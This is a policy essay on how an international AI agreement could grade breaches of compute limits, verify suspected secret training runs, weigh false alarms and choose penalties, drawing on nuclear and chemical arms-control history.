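The equivalent for AI would be the amount of forbidden computation that gives a violator something the other parties cannot respond to in time. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to reach that amount, counted from the start of the breach. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term for the time a country would take to develop dangerous AI capabilities, but there is no international consensus on which capabilities count as dangerous.

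Without that consensus, the parties cannot derive a significant quantity of computation in the way the IAEA derives one for plutonium. Mauricio Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that getting the nuclear material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that design and assembly are comparatively simple. Controlling the material therefore does much to control the weapon. The amount needed is also stable, and the IAEA's figures for enriched uranium date from 1980. Computation, by contrast, is only one ingredient of a capable model, and the amount needed keeps falling. Harack, Trager and colleagues plan in *Verification for International AI Governance* for the possibility that it falls rapidly and that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss.

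One way round the problem is to measure an excess in time. Suppose that one party obeys a compute limit and another exceeds it by a factor of *k*. If algorithms improve by a factor of *g* each year, the law-abiding party will be able to match the forbidden model within the limit after

log *k* / log *g* years.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, using 10% more computation than allowed equals about one month of algorithmic progress. Using twice the allowed amount equals nearly eight months, and using ten times the amount equals just over two years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same breaches equal about two weeks, under four months and one year. This calculation is crude because it treats computation and better algorithms as interchangeable. It also assumes that research continues. If the agreement restricts research too, the compliant party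 might take much longer to catch up.

The injured party could instead answer with a forbidden run of its own. The violator's lead is then the time the injured party takes to discover the run and prepare its own, plus any difference in how long the two runs take. Suppose the violator trains with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation in a 16-bit format, which takes 23 days. The injured party finds out on day 30, spends 60 days deciding and preparing, and repeats the run on 50,000 H100s in 47 days, finishing nearly four months after the violator.

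If both parties had the same number of chips, the lead would be 90 days whatever the size of the run, because it would come entirely from the delay in detecting and responding. The size of the excess determines what the violator has during those 90 days. This example fails Nitze's test regardless of the excess, because the breach was discovered a week after the run ended. It also shows that Article 60's three-month notice period would suit AI poorly unless the parties treated every such breach as urgent.

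Whether a lead of four months is dangerous is the most disputed part of the calculation. A government that expects AI to accelerate AI research may think a few months decisive, because the leader could use its model to build a better one, while a government that expects rivals to copy each advance quickly may not worry about a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development, shows how much depends on this. If a leader that breaks the pause needs 12 months of full-speed progress to make its advantage decisive, and that period shrinks as computing power grows, the pause stops holding at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9. The 12 months is an assumption, and nobody has measured how long a lead takes to become decisive.

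In the same model's main example, a follower that breaks the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. The monitoring required to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to this time, so the stronger follower requires about 2.7 times as much. An excess that is tolerable from a country with few chips may therefore be significant from one with many.

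### An illustrative grading

The parties could still choose a figure, as the IAEA did, and revise it as they learn more. The grading below is illustrative and does not come from any draft or treaty. It assumes that the parties consider a lead under one month harmless and a lead over six months dangerous, and that algorithms improve threefold a year. By the formula above, leads of one and six months correspond to excesses of about 10% and 75%.

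| | Minor | Serious | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over the limit | Up to 10% | 10% to 75% | Over 75% |
| Concealment | The party reported it | The party left it out of a declaration but did not hide it | Hidden site, false records or obstruction of inspectors |
| Intent | Honest mistake that the records bear out | Carelessness, or disregard of a warning | Deliberate plan |
| Progress when found | Stopped, with every copy of the model accounted for | Still running at a known site | Finished, with copies possibly elsewhere |

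The parties would also need a rule for combining the four rows. A simple one is to grade the breach by how far the size the run was set up to reach exceeds the limit, then raise it one grade if there is significant concealment or intent. A finished model above the limit would count as a significant breach, however small the excess, if any copies were unaccounted for, since nobody could undo the breach. Three invented cases, which all assume a limit of 10^24 FLOP, show how this would work.

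In the first case, a company restarts a run after a hardware failure, miscounts the lost work and finishes 6% over the limit. It reports the mistake two days later and hands over its logs, and inspectors find every copy of the model. This is a minor breach. The company could delete the model and repeat the run correctly, with little harm to anyone.

In the second, inspectors discover 2,000 H100s in a warehouse that its owner has disguised with false purchase records. The machines are three and a half days into a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP that would have taken 58 days. So far they have performed 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit, and the violator has gained nothing. This still counts as a significant breach because the grading uses the run's planned size. That seems right, since only the inspectors' luck or skill prevented the harm. The run's progress matters more for the response, because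 the other parties have almost eight weeks to stop it and do not need to race to match it.

The weakness of this rule is that it relies on evidence the violator can destroy. If the violator had wiped the files that showed the planned size, inspectors could prove only a hidden cluster and a modest amount of training. With no excess to measure, the breach would count as serious rather than significant. An agreement could address this by presuming that a hidden cluster was intended for the largest training run it could complete in, say, six months. The accused party should be able to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the chips were used for weather forecasting.

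In the third case, a company trains a model exactly to the limit, then extends the training six times in a year. Each extension adds 8% of the limit, and each time the company reports an accounting error. Each breach is minor on its own, but together they exceed the limit by 48%, which is serious. By the third or fourth "error", most observers would conclude that the company was exceeding the limit on purpose. That would make the breach significant. The grading produces this result only if the parties keep a running total for each model.

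### Small breaches and large reactions

People who object to grading breaches at all worry mainly about the third case. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, states the principle: "If the treaties are important, then so are violations." The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written during the Cold War, attacked the assumption that secret violations were irrelevant because they brought little advantage. It argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25, a new intercontinental missile, as an example.

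Limits can erode in this way. Between the world wars, naval treaties restricted the tonnage of warships but gave no reliable way to check it. Japan and Germany built ships well over their allowances (Thielmann 2010, *New START Verification*). Thielmann blames both the lack of verification and the other parties' weak resolve, so the episode does not prove that tolerance alone was at fault.

Two of the existing tests deal with accumulation. At Senate hearings in 1992, Secretary of State James A. Baker III repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes that quantity in small amounts over an accounting period. An AI agreement could copy this by keeping a running total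 for each party as well as each model. A patient violator might stay just below the limit, but it would then gain little in any one period. Even when a small breach is tolerated, it should therefore draw a light response and go on a permanent record.

The opposite mistake is to treat every error as grave, which the INF Treaty would probably not have survived. A 1993 US government report listed six Soviet violations. The Soviets had moved missiles on their launchers in ways the treaty did not allow, though they notified the United States of nearly 200 of these journeys themselves. They left two missiles at a base after they should have removed them, and for ten days in 1990 they refused to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister attributes most of this to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and judges none of the six militarily significant. The two sides settled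 most of the problems by changing a practice or redrawing a boundary. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, and the United States would have put that at risk for very little if it had declared a material breach over the X-rays.

A seventh item, 72 undeclared SS-23 missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, was more troubling. The American government called this a probable violation and accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith, but still concluded that the treaty had strengthened Western security. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after a different dispute, in which each side accused the other of breaches. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from this history that governments should raise compliance concerns early and confidentially, because disputes tend to harden into fixed positions once they become public. This is another reason to grade breaches by severity,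 since a government can then discuss a minor breach quietly without seeming to excuse a major one.

A more recent case shows that governments can judge whether a violation occurred separately from whether it is significant. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Russia stopped allowing inspections and, in 2023, stopped supplying data. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) said that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024. It called this a "serious compliance concern" but did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security. The Senate had required separate answers to these two questions when it approved the treaty.

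The officials could be fairly relaxed because, even without inspections, they were highly confident that there had been no large excess. An AI monitor might not have that confidence, since a site large enough for a forbidden run can be hard to see from outside. If a party refuses access to such a site, the others can't measure any excess. They could reasonably judge how serious the refusal is by the largest run the site could hold, and treat it as less serious if the party later lets inspectors in.

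### Significant to whom

Deciding which breaches are significant is simpler when a treaty has only two parties. Roberts observes that the idea of militarily significant cheating came from the Cold War, when the United States only had to ask whether a Soviet violation threatened it. When a treaty has many members, those not threatened by a breach might not join a coalition to enforce the treaty, as the cases of Iraq and North Korea suggested to Roberts.

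How far this applies to AI depends on what the members fear. If the danger is that one country gains a military lead, a secret training run matters greatly to its rivals and perhaps hardly at all to a distant state with no chips. Under Article 60, the rivals are "specially affected" and may suspend the agreement between themselves and the violator. But a training limit is hard to suspend towards only one country. If a rival trains a larger model in response, it can use that model in its dealings with any country, so the other members lose protection too.

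If the danger is that nobody can control the model, the breach threatens every member, and each could argue that it "radically changes the position of every party". Each could then suspend its own obligations, which would permit more of the training runs members feared. It would make more sense for the other members to act unanimously against the violator alone, but any one of them could block this, including an ally of the violator or a country that depends on it for chips. Negotiators can avoid both outcomes by specifying which breaches count as affecting everyone and which members may respond to the rest.

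## From suspicious data to a finding of violation

Before the parties can decide how serious a breach is, somebody has to establish that it happened, and the first sign will often be weak. Suppose the operator of a declared data centre reports that its chips were mostly idle for two weeks, but the electricity meter shows the building drawing close to full power. The operator may have hidden a training run. But the meter may be faulty, or the chips may have been running a weather simulation that nobody logged or doing classified work for the military. Tips from informants and intelligence agencies can be just as ambiguous.

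*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists steps for following up suspicious data, in order of increasing cost and hostility. The monitor first asks for clarification. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, it opens a focused investigation, for example by sampling more of the chips' recorded work and interviewing more employees. This would cost too much to do everywhere, but the prospect of it gives operators a reason to keep careful records. Similarly, the IAEA often responds to an ambiguous finding by retaking a nuclear facility's inventory, which is slow and expensive.

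More intrusive checks come next. In normal times, an automated test of a company's code and data might return only a yes or a no, so that inspectors learn almost nothing else. During an investigation, the test could return more detail, though even a few kilobytes might leak an algorithm, and eventually inspectors might read the code. In an extreme case, the monitor could demand that the country switch off some or all of its declared clusters until the investigation ends. This would have a high economic cost, and it would stop any violation on those chips but not on chips the monitor doesn't know about.

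Investigators also have to work out who is responsible. If a company rents chips from a cloud provider and trains a forbidden model on them, the company, the provider and the host government could each be at fault. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a provider or government that fails to report a violation is probably complicit, because it can usually notice one on its own machines or territory before an international monitor does. This inference seems reasonable for a very large training run but weak for a small one, which a government might miss.

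### Who decides

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspection the default. A member has ten days to answer another member's request for clarification. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another's territory without asking for clarification first. The head of the convention's secretariat checks that the request is in order and begins preparations. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.

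The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both states sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it.

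The accused state must let the inspectors in, although it may shield equipment and information that have nothing to do with the convention. The Council then reviews their report and considers whether a breach occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. An accuser that did so may have to pay some of the costs. Both states may take part in this review. The convention therefore makes it hard to stop inspectors from collecting the facts, but leaves the finding of violation to a political body.

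However, a challenge inspection happens only if a state requests it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states have historically not requested one against a violator backed by a great power. For example, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues want anomalies in computing data to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse a powerful one. Whether this would work depends on how many of the anomalies are false alarms.

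The IAEA separates the finding from the response. Its inspectors report suspected non-compliance to the Director General, who takes the matter to the Board of Governors, where none of the 35 member states has a veto. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members do have a veto. A permanent member or its ally could therefore be found non-compliant and still escape punishment by the Council. This separation might still be useful in an AI agreement, because a finding that the accused state can't block gives other governments a common basis for their own responses, even if the Security Council does nothing.

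The bilateral treaties of the Cold War had no independent judge of violations. The two sides could raise complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission, set up through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and in its counterpart under the INF Treaty, the Special Verification Commission. If they couldn't agree, each government decided for itself whether a violation had occurred. Roberts quotes an American secretary of defense who called the SALT body "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Krass took a much more favorable view of such commissions in a 1985 study quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The study describes permanent consultation among experts as perhaps the most important form of cooperation, because experts can deal with ambiguities and technical violations promptly.

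These treaties had strong inspection provisions even though they had no judge. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, with extra weight for deep access and for inspections that a party cannot delay or refuse. The three highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of weights, but their explanation for the pattern is plausible. Two rivals of similar strength could each demand rigorous access, and each had to grant it to get it. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, without anyone having to accuse the Soviet Union of a violation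 first.

This arrangement is difficult to extend to many countries. In the 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors almost half the time. With a neutral inspectorate, the members of a large treaty do not have to inspect one another, and an accused state finds it harder to dismiss the results as political. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* adds that many countries lack the intelligence resources of the United States and must rely on the treaty's organisation, but members sometimes disagree about how large a role the organisation should have.

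### Whether an accused member can block its own case

Under the MIRI draft, a party with a concern notifies the accused party, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days because AI moves quickly, and they think even five may be too many. A party that is still dissatisfied can ask the Executive Council to adjudicate or to approve a challenge inspection. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

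The draft sets no deadline for the Council to decide. Clarification and access together take up to six days, which is half the time a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need for a forbidden run. If the Council debated for a week between those steps, a run started on the day of the complaint could finish before inspectors got in. A party with credible information may request an inspection immediately, which would skip the five days of clarification, but the Council could still take a week to decide.

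The voting rule is a larger problem. The Council, whose first members are the United States and China, approves challenge inspections by consensus, and no provision stops an accused member from voting. Suppose American intelligence agencies suspect a hidden cluster in China. If the United States requests an inspection, China can block it by voting no. This would not break the agreement, because China's duty to open the site begins only when the Council calls for an inspection.

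The United States might then ask the Council to find a violation on the evidence it already has. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word. On the more natural reading, it covers findings, so China can block this one too. The United States could do the same if China accused it, and either country could protect an ally. If a finding counts as a reaction instead, the draft has no voting rule for it. Even when the Council approves an inspection, the accused party can reject the inspectors, although agreeing on lists of inspectors in advance should make this power harder to abuse.

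The draft works much like a SALT commission between its two leading members, but for every other party it is closer to a court with an American and a Chinese judge. Scher and colleagues appear to have chosen this deliberately, because they expect both countries to insist on reaching their own conclusions. The draft gives both countries all the technical body's information and lets each run its own verification effort. American and Chinese inspectors would also have access to declared facilities, so the veto mainly protects undeclared ones, where a government would be most likely to hide a run. The draft also lets a party act on "credible evidence", with force as a last resort, without waiting for a finding, so a country that can't get an inspection has a reason to skip to more dangerous measures.

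The If Anyone Builds It version avoids the veto. Its Council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states, and a majority can approve an inspection. An accused member may vote, but to block an inspection it needs seven others to oppose it or abstain. If the member loses and still refuses entry, it commits a visible breach that can be used as evidence against it, which is probably the main advantage of majority voting. The disadvantage is that other governments could send inspectors into the most sensitive computing sites in the United States or China, which would make both less likely to sign.

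Negotiators who want to keep a two-member Council cannot copy the rule that excludes the accuser and the accused, since nobody would be left to vote. They could instead let each member demand inspections without the Council's approval, up to the annual limit of 20. That limit already gives the accused some protection against harassment, so the accused may not need a veto as well.

### How often an alarm is right

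Suppose that a monitor checks a number of sites every month, and that 2% of these monitored months contain a violation. The monitor catches 90% of the violations, but 5% of innocent months also raise an alarm. Out of 1,000 months, 20 contain a violation, and 18 of those raise an alarm. The other 980 are innocent, and 49 of them raise an alarm too. The chance that an alarm means a violation is therefore

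18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

This is much lower than most people would expect from a monitor that catches 90% of violations, because months without a violation are so common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

Now suppose that inspectors follow up each of the 67 alarms with a second check that has the same error rates. If the first check used the electricity meter, the second might re-run a sample of the recorded work. Provided that the two checks make their errors independently, the second confirms 16.2 of the 18 real violations, on average, and only 2.45 of the 49 false alarms:

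16.2 / (16.2 + 2.45) ≈ 87%.

Because a violation has to trip both checks, the monitor confirms 81% of violations instead of 90%. A third check would raise the share of findings that are correct from 87% to 99%, but the monitor would then confirm only 73% of violations.

The result also depends heavily on the two checks being independent. A military computing centre might look suspicious in both its electricity use and its network traffic for the same innocent reason. If the second check wrongly confirms half of the false alarms because of such overlaps, 24.5 of them remain, and the chance that an alarm flagged by both checks is real is only 40%. Inspectors should therefore choose a second check whose errors are likely to have different causes from those of the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

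Nobody knows the true share of months that contain a violation. The next table keeps the same error rates and changes only that assumption.

| Share of months with a violation | Chance of a violation after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 39% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 20% | 82% | 99% |

Two governments could accept the same data and error rates and still disagree about what an alarm means. One that expects its rival to cheat would treat a single alarm as strong evidence of a violation, while one that thinks cheating is rare would assume the equipment was faulty. A second check narrows their disagreement but may not resolve it.

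A monitor that checks 50 suspected sites in one country every month makes 600 checks a year and gets about 40 alarms, twice the limit of 20 inspections. After a second remote check, about 11 alarms remain. The automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would probably have to wait for this second check. Otherwise most inspections would be at innocent sites, which would annoy the hosts, and frequent false alarms may also weaken deterrence.

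### Yellow Rain

How sure the parties need to be depends on what they intend to do. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, suggests that a "preponderance of evidence", the standard in civil lawsuits, may be enough for a public expression of concern or a challenge inspection. An accusation meant to persuade other governments to impose sanctions should come closer to the standard of a criminal trial. In the example above, it takes two independent alarms to meet even the lower standard, and few criminal courts would convict on the resulting probability of 87%. For AI, a still lower standard for inspections seems defensible, because an inspection is how the parties resolve the doubt, and it does limited harm to an innocent party that can protect its secrets.

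Tucker examines an accusation that failed. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying mycotoxins (poisons made by fungi) to its allies in Laos and Cambodia, and of using them itself in Afghanistan. The evidence included refugees' accounts of a toxic yellow rain, statements by defectors, secret intelligence and leaves with yellow spots. An American laboratory had found the toxins on some of the leaves.

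Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and his colleagues argued instead that the spots were honeybee droppings. The spots consisted mainly of pollen, and the grains were hollow, as though bees had digested them. In 1984 Meselson and two bee specialists watched swarms in Thailand produce yellow showers that covered an acre or more. British and US Army laboratories tested about 130 environmental samples and found no toxins. Defenders of the accusation replied that the toxins could have broken down in storage. They also asked why bees would choose villages where rebels were fighting communist governments. The United States had not withdrawn the charge when Tucker wrote, and he regarded the matter as unresolved.

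He is much clearer about the investigation, which broke ordinary rules of evidence. Refugees passed samples to relief workers and officials without a reliable record of who had handled them. Interviewers asked leading questions and let Hmong military leaders choose the witnesses. (The Hmong are a people of northern Laos, many of whom had fought the communists.) Proper comparison samples were often missing. When Canadian scientists tested 270 people in Thailand who had not reported any attack, five had the toxins in their blood, which suggested a positive test might have an innocent cause. An American toxicologist objected that these people ate differently from the villagers.

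The evidence was also less independent than it looked. According to Tucker, no strand was convincing on its own, but intelligence analysts found the strands convincing together. Yet nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two refugee camps run by former officers of the Hmong army. If a rumour spread through those camps, many refugees could have given interviewers the same false account.

An AI agreement could adopt better methods. Inspectors could divide each set of logs between laboratories that work separately, record everyone who handles the data, and test their methods on sites known to be compliant to measure the false-alarm rate. Tucker stresses that the parties should agree on such procedures before any dispute begins, as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have done for alleged attacks. In 1981 no agreed procedure existed, and the officials directing the American inquiry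 had a political stake in its result. A separate United Nations inquiry could not settle the question, partly because Laos and Vietnam kept its experts away from the sites.

### Evidence that a government cannot show

American officials also said they had compelling evidence of Yellow Rain that they could not publish. Many scientists and analysts outside the government refused to take this on trust. The same thing could easily happen with AI. The best evidence of a secret training run might be an intercepted call or a report from an informant at a chip supplier, and sharing it with other governments could expose the source.

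The MIRI draft does a poor job of keeping evidence secret from its two leading members, the United States and China. It includes protections for state secrets and whistleblowers' identities, but it also requires the technical body to give both countries all the information it receives, unfiltered. If the United States sent the body a secret report about a hidden Chinese cluster, the body would apparently have to show it to China, so American agencies would presumably withhold their best evidence.

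A government can sometimes use secret evidence as a lead instead, telling inspectors where to look so they can collect their own evidence that everybody can see. Scher and colleagues mention that the IAEA called for a special inspection in North Korea over undeclared plutonium production after receiving intelligence from member states. This approach needs an inspection that the accused can't veto, which is another reason to change the draft's voting rule.

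Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official whom Tucker quotes, thought the demand for public proof went too far. He argued that "the world is not a courtroom" and that strict standards would leave future violations unpunished. He thought the Yellow Rain evidence might not have been enough to convict but justified speaking out, since lives were at risk. Tucker accepts that governments may have to act on incomplete evidence, but he says the remaining doubt should come from the limits of sound methods, not from careless work. His other example is the American missile strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998. The public case for it rested on one soil sample that no second laboratory had confirmed, and it failed to persuade international opinion.

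Daley suggests a compromise for sensitive tests of a monitoring system. A panel of people who have security clearance, or whom both sides trust, would keep the methods secret and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. The parties could ask a similar panel to examine secret evidence of a violation. Daley admits that a panel cannot create shared confidence if the parties distrust it.

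### Adequate proof as a political settlement

Daley argues, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, that political actors have to decide how much doubt to accept. Science can establish what a sensor detects, how often it gives a false alarm and how much an evasion would cost, but not how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. The offers of three and seven inspections in 1963 were political decisions about how much risk to tolerate.

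Daley's main illustration is cavity decoupling, in which a tester muffles the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but nobody could be sure how well it would work in practice, because that depended on the geology, the construction of the cavity and the other traces the tester would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how hard the evasion would be and what would happen to a tester who was caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

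He expects the same dispute over compute thresholds. The parties will have to decide how small an undeclared run the monitor must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Some objections will reveal real defects, but others will be what he calls "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", which opponents use to argue that no agreement could ever be verified.

Daley's argument is about whether monitoring is good enough for governments to sign an agreement, but it applies equally to a finding of violation. The 87% in the worked example is calculated, but whether it justifies a finding depends on how the parties compare the harm of a false accusation with the harm of a missed training run. A government that fears human extinction might want to act on 27%, while one whose companies would suffer under sanctions might require 99%.

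The parties are more likely to agree on a standard before a case arises, when neither knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. They could write it as a procedure rather than a percentage. One alarm might entitle a party to clarification, and two independent alarms to an inspection. A finding of violation might require physical evidence or records confirmed by a second laboratory. Daley recommends joint technical tests before negotiating positions become fixed. He points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, and he thinks these could begin unofficially or within individual countries.

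## Penalties and remedies short of force

A violation doesn't always call for a penalty. Suppose a cloud company leaves 300 chips off its country's register because its staff misread the rule on networked machines. A clearer rule and some help with the paperwork would solve the problem without sanctions.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that treaty breaches are usually not deliberate cheating. In their view, governments negotiate terms that suit them and generally intend to keep them. When they fail, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or changes that take longer than planned. Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions expensive, hard to organise and often of doubtful legitimacy, and preferred to manage compliance through reporting, consultation and technical help.

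In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that most states keep most treaties, but suspected that many treaties require little that the members wouldn't have done anyway. They call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they otherwise would. Members of a deep treaty have more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so the threatened punishment has to be larger. If states keep shallow treaties without any threat of punishment, that is weak evidence that they would keep a deep one.

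The MIRI draft would be very deep, since it would end the growth of frontier training. Daley's reference agreement is shallower because it permits runs of any size, although admitting a rival's monitors is still a large concession. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact between governments without trust should make cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that compliance is the rational choice. This is close to the view of Downs and his co-authors, and it seems right for a hidden cluster. Muddled declarations will probably be far more common, and for those the managerial approach takes less effort and is likely to work better. An agreement therefore needs responses that range from mild to severe.

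### A ladder of responses

Two other proposals extend Daley's short list of closer inspection and suspended market access. Article XI of the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council order more monitoring or restrictions on AI work, make a violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend sabotage and military action. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds withdrawing security guarantees and shared AI benefits, and responding to a breach by breaching the agreement in turn. The table arranges the main non-military options roughly from mildest to most severe. Its entries are judgements and would vary with the violator.

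| Response | Time until it hurts | Can the parties undo it? | Cost to those who impose it | Effect on the violator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | Days | Yes | Inspectors' time | None, though a second breach becomes harder |
| Limits on declared chips | Days to weeks | Yes | Small | Stops further training at known sites |
| Loss of shared AI benefits | Hours to weeks | Yes | Lost fees and goodwill | Small |
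| Closed markets | Months | Mostly | Lost trade, possible retaliation | Cuts the commercial profit from a forbidden model |
| Chip export controls | A year or more | Yes, unless the violator builds its own industry | Lost chip sales | Slows the next model |
| Surrender of hardware | Weeks | Only if the chips survive | Small if the violator cooperates | Slows the next model and limits use of the present one |
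| Broad economic sanctions | Months to years | Legally yes, though trade may not return | Very high between large economies | None directly |
| Suspension of the agreement | Months, while the injured party catches up | With difficulty | Loss of the agreement's protection | Removes the lead if the injured party can match it |

Extra inspections work as a penalty only if ordinary inspections can be expanded. The MIRI draft already provides for continuous verification at declared clusters, so the Council could add little there. It could raise the annual limit of 20 challenge inspections for the violator, or place American and Chinese auditors inside more of the violator's companies. These measures would suit a party that had hidden a few hundred chips, because the other parties would mainly want to know whether it had hidden more.

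The Council could also restrict what the violator's declared chips can do. Article VII of the draft lets the technical body limit the chips' speed, the number formats they use and the bandwidth between them. These limits are intended for verification, but they would also work as a penalty. With 2025 algorithms, training a model needs much more bandwidth than running a finished one. Slower network cables would therefore stop a violator from training new models while hospitals and businesses kept using existing ones. Inspectors could put the faster cables back once the violator complied again.

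Suspending access to other members' models would hurt a small country that relies on them the same day, but would hardly affect the United States or China, which have their own. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes making access to markets depend on compliance with global AI standards. Closing markets to products built on a forbidden model would remove part of the reward for a developer seeking profit, but it would not reduce any military advantage the model provided. Customers in the countries imposing the penalty would also lose the products.

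### Chips, hardware and sanctions

Export controls act slowly on a country that already has chips, because it keeps them. The pressure grows as the chips age, since they are typically useful for only a few years. Scher and colleagues would control chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, because a country that has the equipment can go on making chips for many years, even after it leaves the agreement.

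The United States already restricts chip sales to China without any agreement, so to use those controls as a penalty, it would first have to relax some of them as part of the bargain. It may still be able to threaten to cut off the access China has now. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips and gets around the controls by using chips in the cloud. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes renting as perhaps the biggest loophole in the controls, and reports on a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would close it. If the United States closed the loophole now, it would have less access left to threaten under a later agreement.

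This threat is also available mainly to the United States. Transformer argues that the United States can slow China's AI development for as long as China trains its advanced models on American chips. China can respond by restricting rare-earth metals, as it did in its 2025 trade dispute with the United States, but it has no equivalent way to slow American AI development. Each use of the threat gives China another reason to make its own chips, and the threat will stop working once China can do so.

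Making a violator surrender hardware is a more direct remedy. A violator with 100,000 H100s, worth about $3 billion at $30,000 each, would lose $1.5 billion by giving up half of them, and its next run of 10^26 FLOP would take 47 days instead of 23. Article XI of the MIRI draft doesn't specify how many chips a violator must give up, who receives them or whether the owner ever gets them back. Storing the chips under seal would be easier to reverse than destroying them, and it would still penalize the violator, because a year in storage uses up a good part of a chip's working life. Either way, the violator has to hand the chips over, and if it refuses, it commits another clear breach but keeps the chips.

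They would then be left with economic sanctions. The draft lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, along with an appeal to the UN Security Council. Governments can freeze assets and refuse visas within days and with little harm to themselves, but a state that wants a decisive lead in AI is unlikely to stop pursuing one because some officials cannot travel. Broad trade sanctions are more serious, but Iklé's doubt that sanctions would last applies strongly to the United States and China, because they would ruin many companies in both countries.

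*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that in ambiguous cases, only part of a penalty be imposed, or that it be imposed with some probability. Otherwise a party could commit a serious violation through a series of acts that each leave room for doubt. If the full penalty were a year's exclusion from a market and the evidence made a violation 40% likely, the party might lose access for about five months. An innocent party would lose the same five months, so the approach is hard to defend except for mild penalties that the other parties can reverse.

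### Suspending the agreement in return

The injured party may also stop complying. This can remove a violator's lead if the injured party has the chips and staff to catch up, and it takes away whatever the violator gained from the injured party's restraint.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simple model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* to ask when that loss is enough to deter cheating. In the model, two blocs can either keep an agreement or race, and a race may end in a catastrophe that harms both. They conclude that a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. This assumes that each side values winning about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and that the first to cheat has at most a 75% chance of winning.

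A rough calculation gives much the same answer. If the existing balance is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0, the first to cheat can expect

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

which is about what it already has. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be worse than losing should therefore comply. But a government that valued winning at three times the existing balance would expect about 2, and the prospect of a renewed race would not deter it.

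An injured party does not have to suspend its compliance completely. Under an agreement like Daley's, it could carry out one undeclared run of the same size and then return to compliance. The MIRI draft treats any such run as dangerous, so its parties would have more reason to rely on penalties involving hardware and trade.

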